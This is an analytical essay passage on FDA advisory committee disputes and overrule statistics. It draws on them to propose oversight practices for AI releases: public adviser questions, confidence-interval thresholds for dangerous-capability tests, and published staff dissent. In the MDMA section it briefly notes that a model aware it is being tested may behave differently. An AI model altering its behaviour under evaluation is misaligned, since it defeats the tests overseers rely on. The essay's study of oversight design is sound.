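Eteplirsen, Sarepta's drug for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, led to one of the best-documented disputes. In this fatal disease, the body makes almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. The main study had only 12 boys, and Sarepta compared them with untreated boys from other records. On 25 April 2016, after dozens of patients and relatives spoke, the FDA's advisory committee voted 7–6 that Sarepta had not shown that the drug produced enough dystrophin to be reasonably likely to help. It also voted 7–3, with three abstentions, that the study did not show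 that the drug worked.

Ellis Unger, who ran the FDA office reviewing the drug, wanted to refuse it. Janet Woodcock, head of the agency's drug centre, overruled him. In a later set of patients, average dystrophin had risen from 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44%, and Woodcock thought even a small increase might help. Unger appealed to the dispute board, but Commissioner Robert Califf let Woodcock's decision stand, and the FDA granted accelerated approval on 19 September. It required a trial to test whether the drug improved movement, but that trial did not start until 2020.

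The agency published the memos from both sides. Readers could see who had made the final judgement and that the dispute was about how much dystrophin was enough, though the memos did not settle whether eteplirsen worked.

Biogen tested aducanumab, its drug for Alzheimer's disease, in two large and almost identical trials. It stopped both in March 2019 because they seemed likely to fail. After analysing more data, it found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% less than those on placebo, while the other trial still showed no benefit. If a drug has no effect, at least one of two trials will still appear to succeed about 5% of the time, even without the complications of stopping early.

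The FDA and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document for this meeting, although the agency's statistician disagreed with its favourable assessment. On 6 November 2020, the committee voted on whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA nevertheless granted accelerated approval on 7 June 2021, on the grounds that the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's.

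At the meeting, the FDA had told the committee that it was not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit. It then approved the drug on that basis, without having asked the committee to judge it. Three committee members resigned. In 2022, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. On 31 January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, for business reasons. The provisional approval therefore ended before the trial could establish whether the drug helped patients.

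The committee and the agency agreed about MDMA. Lykos Therapeutics wanted approval to use the drug alongside therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. In its second large trial, 71% of participants who took MDMA no longer met the criteria for the disorder, compared with 48% of those who had therapy with a placebo. But MDMA has obvious effects, and about 94% of the people who took it and 75% of the placebo group guessed correctly which they had been given. Participants' hope or disappointment could therefore explain some of the difference, much as a model's awareness that it is being tested can affect its behaviour.

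On 4 June 2024, the committee voted 9–2 that the data did not show that the treatment worked, and 10–1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks even with restricted distribution. The FDA refused approval on 9 August and asked for another large trial. The new trial would also need a better way to deal with people's expectations, because adding participants to a trial of the same design would not have solved that problem.

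### How often the FDA overrules its advisers

The two largest studies seem to contradict each other. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) found that when the FDA departed from a committee's advice, it was usually stricter than the committee, while *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng et al., 2023) found that it was usually more lenient. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* gives a count for 2025 by the investment bank Jefferies.

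| Source | Sample | FDA departed from the advice | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 376 voting meetings on medical products, 2008–2015 | 22% | 75% stricter |
| Daval and colleagues, one year after the vote | 215 votes on new drugs, 2010–2021 | 14% | 73% stricter |
| Daval and colleagues, by November 2022 | 207 votes on new drugs, 2010–2021 | 12% | 80% more lenient |
| *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members* | 88 drug meetings, 2017–2021 | 15% | Not broken down here |
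| BioSpace, from Jefferies | 7 meetings, 2025 | 43% | Two of three more lenient |

Most of the contradiction disappears if both studies use the same deadline. Daval and colleagues note that the earlier research followed each case for only a year. In their own data, one year after the votes, the FDA had gone against 30 votes on new drugs, and in 22 of those cases it had not approved a drug the committee supported. By November 2022, it had approved nearly all of the drugs with positive votes and 20 of the 60 with negative votes. The median time to approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

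When the FDA approves a drug some time after a negative committee vote, it may be acting on new evidence rather than overruling the committee. It approved an additional use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab after the trial its advisers had wanted to wait for was complete. But it approved two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, before the trials its advisers wanted to see had finished. The FDA rarely asks a committee to vote again. It did so for six drugs that had received negative votes, and all six received positive votes the second time.

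High agreement also does not show how much influence the committees have. The FDA might follow their advice, or the members might reach the same conclusion as the staff already had. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA disagreed with a committee more often when the committee itself was divided, which fits either explanation. They found no link between disagreement and media coverage, members' conflicts of interest or statements by public speakers.

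The high 2025 figure comes from only seven meetings. Jefferies found that the FDA went against 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024. If that rate had continued, there would still have been about a 9% chance of the FDA going against three or more of seven votes.

### Committees in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from expert panels on individual drugs. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that Tidmarsh considered them redundant and a lot of work. The FDA then said it would decide case by case whether to hold them, according to BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms*. No panel discussed a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026.

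The agency meanwhile began to publish complete response letters, which it had long kept confidential. Critics welcomed this but argued in Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen, that the letters were no substitute for advisory committees. They have a point, because a letter gives the agency's reasons only after the decision, when advisers can no longer influence it. An earlier issue of the newsletter defended committee votes, arguing that the FDA is more likely to explain itself when it has publicly gone against one.

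The FDA resumed advisory committee meetings on individual drugs after several leaders left the agency. On 29 July 2026, one committee voted 9–3 that Capricor Therapeutics had not provided substantial evidence for deramiocel, a cell therapy for heart problems caused by Duchenne muscular dystrophy (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The FDA refused the drug in November.

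That refusal also shows why a company's own account may not be enough. Capricor said the FDA had found "clinical deficiencies", but Wu (2026), in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*, reports that the agency publicly accused the company of "serious data integrity violations". The alleged violations included changing the statistical plan after the fact and breaching blinding, which is meant to conceal who received the treatment.

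The quality of a committee's advice depends on its members. Shortly before the July meetings on deramiocel and RP1, the committee for cell and gene therapies had only four standing members, a former FDA official told BioSpace. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that a different panel that month narrowly supported wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantial evidence that they were safe or effective. Staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before that meeting, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. On 30 September, the FDA (2026) called its committees "a cornerstone" of its work and began a national search for new members.

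### What AI companies could copy

| Step | FDA | Large AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Substantial evidence of benefit and acceptable safety | The company's own thresholds, mostly in words |
| Testing | The company runs trials; FDA staff can reanalyse the data | The company runs most tests; outsiders see what it lets them see |
| Question for advisers | Public | Usually internal |
| Advisers' opinions | Public votes with names and reasons | Usually internal |
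| Staff dissent | Often in the published reviews | Seldom published |
| Decision | A government official | Usually company executives |
| Effect of refusal | The company cannot sell the drug | The company can reverse its own decision |

AI companies could copy the public questions without any new law. The choice of question can decide the outcome. Most members would probably vote no if asked whether the tests show that model K gives novices real help. They would probably also vote no if asked whether the tests show that it gives them little help. A company would have to choose one of these questions before seeing the results, and publish it.

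The FDA has also set numerical thresholds for ruling out a risk. In 2008, concerned that new diabetes drugs might cause heart attacks and strokes, it told companies to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the risk on the new drug divided by the risk on the comparison treatment. The FDA could approve the drug if the top of the interval was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company had to run a larger trial after approval to bring it below 1.3. Companies therefore knew how much uncertainty the agency would accept at approval and how much it would accept in the long run. The FDA proposed replacing this rule in 2020, after years of mostly reassuring trials.

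An AI company could set similar limits for a trial with volunteers. It might allow a release with safeguards if the upper end of the interval for how much the model helped novices was below 30 percentage points, and lift the safeguards only once a larger trial brought that upper end below 10.

Anthropic surveyed sixteen of its staff about Claude Opus 4.6 and followed up only on the answers that implied more risk. Recorded votes like the FDA's would have improved the survey. All sixteen people would have answered at the same time and explained their answers, and any later change of mind would have appeared beside the original vote. Employees might need anonymity to speak freely, but the company could still publish their job titles and reasons.

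Publishing staff disagreements would be just as useful. If AI companies' staff disagreed about 24% of releases, as FDA staff did about approved drugs, the chance of no disagreement in twelve releases would be about 4%. A long series of system cards with no objections would therefore more likely mean that the company left objections out than that nobody had any.

Conditional approval resembles AI companies' practice of treating a model as dangerous when they cannot rule out that it is. Both allow a product to be released before the important question is answered, and the seller may then have little reason to hurry to answer it. OpenAI still had not resolved its precautionary High classification in biology after fourteen months, and eteplirsen's confirmatory trial took longer than that just to start. A condition works better if it has a deadline and a penalty for missing it, such as tighter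 limits on who can use the product.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The FDA does not make money from the drugs it approves, although drug company fees pay for much of its review work. It is less independent of politics. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that the agency changed acting heads again in December 2026, and that some analysts expect it to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term. Its drug committees nearly disappeared and then returned within two years, which shows how much a public process can depend on who is in charge.

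The FDA also has better evidence than AI companies do. Drug makers and AI companies both test their own products, but a drug trial can usually compare similar groups of patients with and without the drug and measure the outcome that matters. Nobody can run such a trial on biological attacks, so AI companies have to rely on proxies.

In all three drug cases, the main question was whether the drug worked, which a company can answer by showing a benefit. The most difficult question about an AI model is whether it lacks a dangerous ability, which no company can fully prove. The FDA's handling of rare side effects is a closer comparison. The agency often approves a drug before anyone can rule them out, then relies on reports from doctors and patients. This works because most side effects first harm people one at a time, so the agency can act before many more people take the drug. With an AI model,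 waiting for the first report of harm could be too late if that harm is a successful attack with a biological weapon.

Drugs and AI models also differ in who bears the risk. Patients with a fatal disease may reasonably accept an uncertain drug, and many told the eteplirsen committee that they wanted to. But the victims of an AI-assisted attack would probably not have used the model or agreed to the risk. This is a reason to accept less doubt about some AI models than the FDA accepts about drugs.

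An FDA refusal is legally binding, so Lykos could not sell MDMA therapy while it disputed the decision. An AI company that copied every other part of the FDA's process could still release a model after a committee voted against it.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

In May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the US Senate that AI needed a safety review like the FDA's before wide release. *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines a plan for "approval regulation", in which a developer would need permission based on the results of required tests. It urges governments to consider the idea seriously, but lists preparations they should make before applying it to the most advanced models.

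Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that simply copying the FDA's approach would suit AI badly because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain and can spread beyond the original user, and many companies may help build and deploy one system. They leave open adopting the approach later, and see better testing and experience with other AI rules as ways to prepare for it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's objections to licensing would also apply to an FDA for AI.

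The problem of defining the product seems especially serious. The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, such as treating melanoma that has stopped responding to other treatment. According to *Certified Safe*, the agency had also approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, each for a stated purpose. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer can change it every few weeks. A regulator could reduce the problem by reviewing only a few dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, but it would still need a rule for when an update counts as a new model.

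An advisory committee would be easier to set up than a licensing agency. Several companies could share one, let it see their unreleased results, and agree to publish its votes and their replies. The committee could not stop a release, but a company that went ahead after a vote against release would have to explain why publicly. The members would need to be independent of all the companies, which may be difficult because so many experts in the field work for them.
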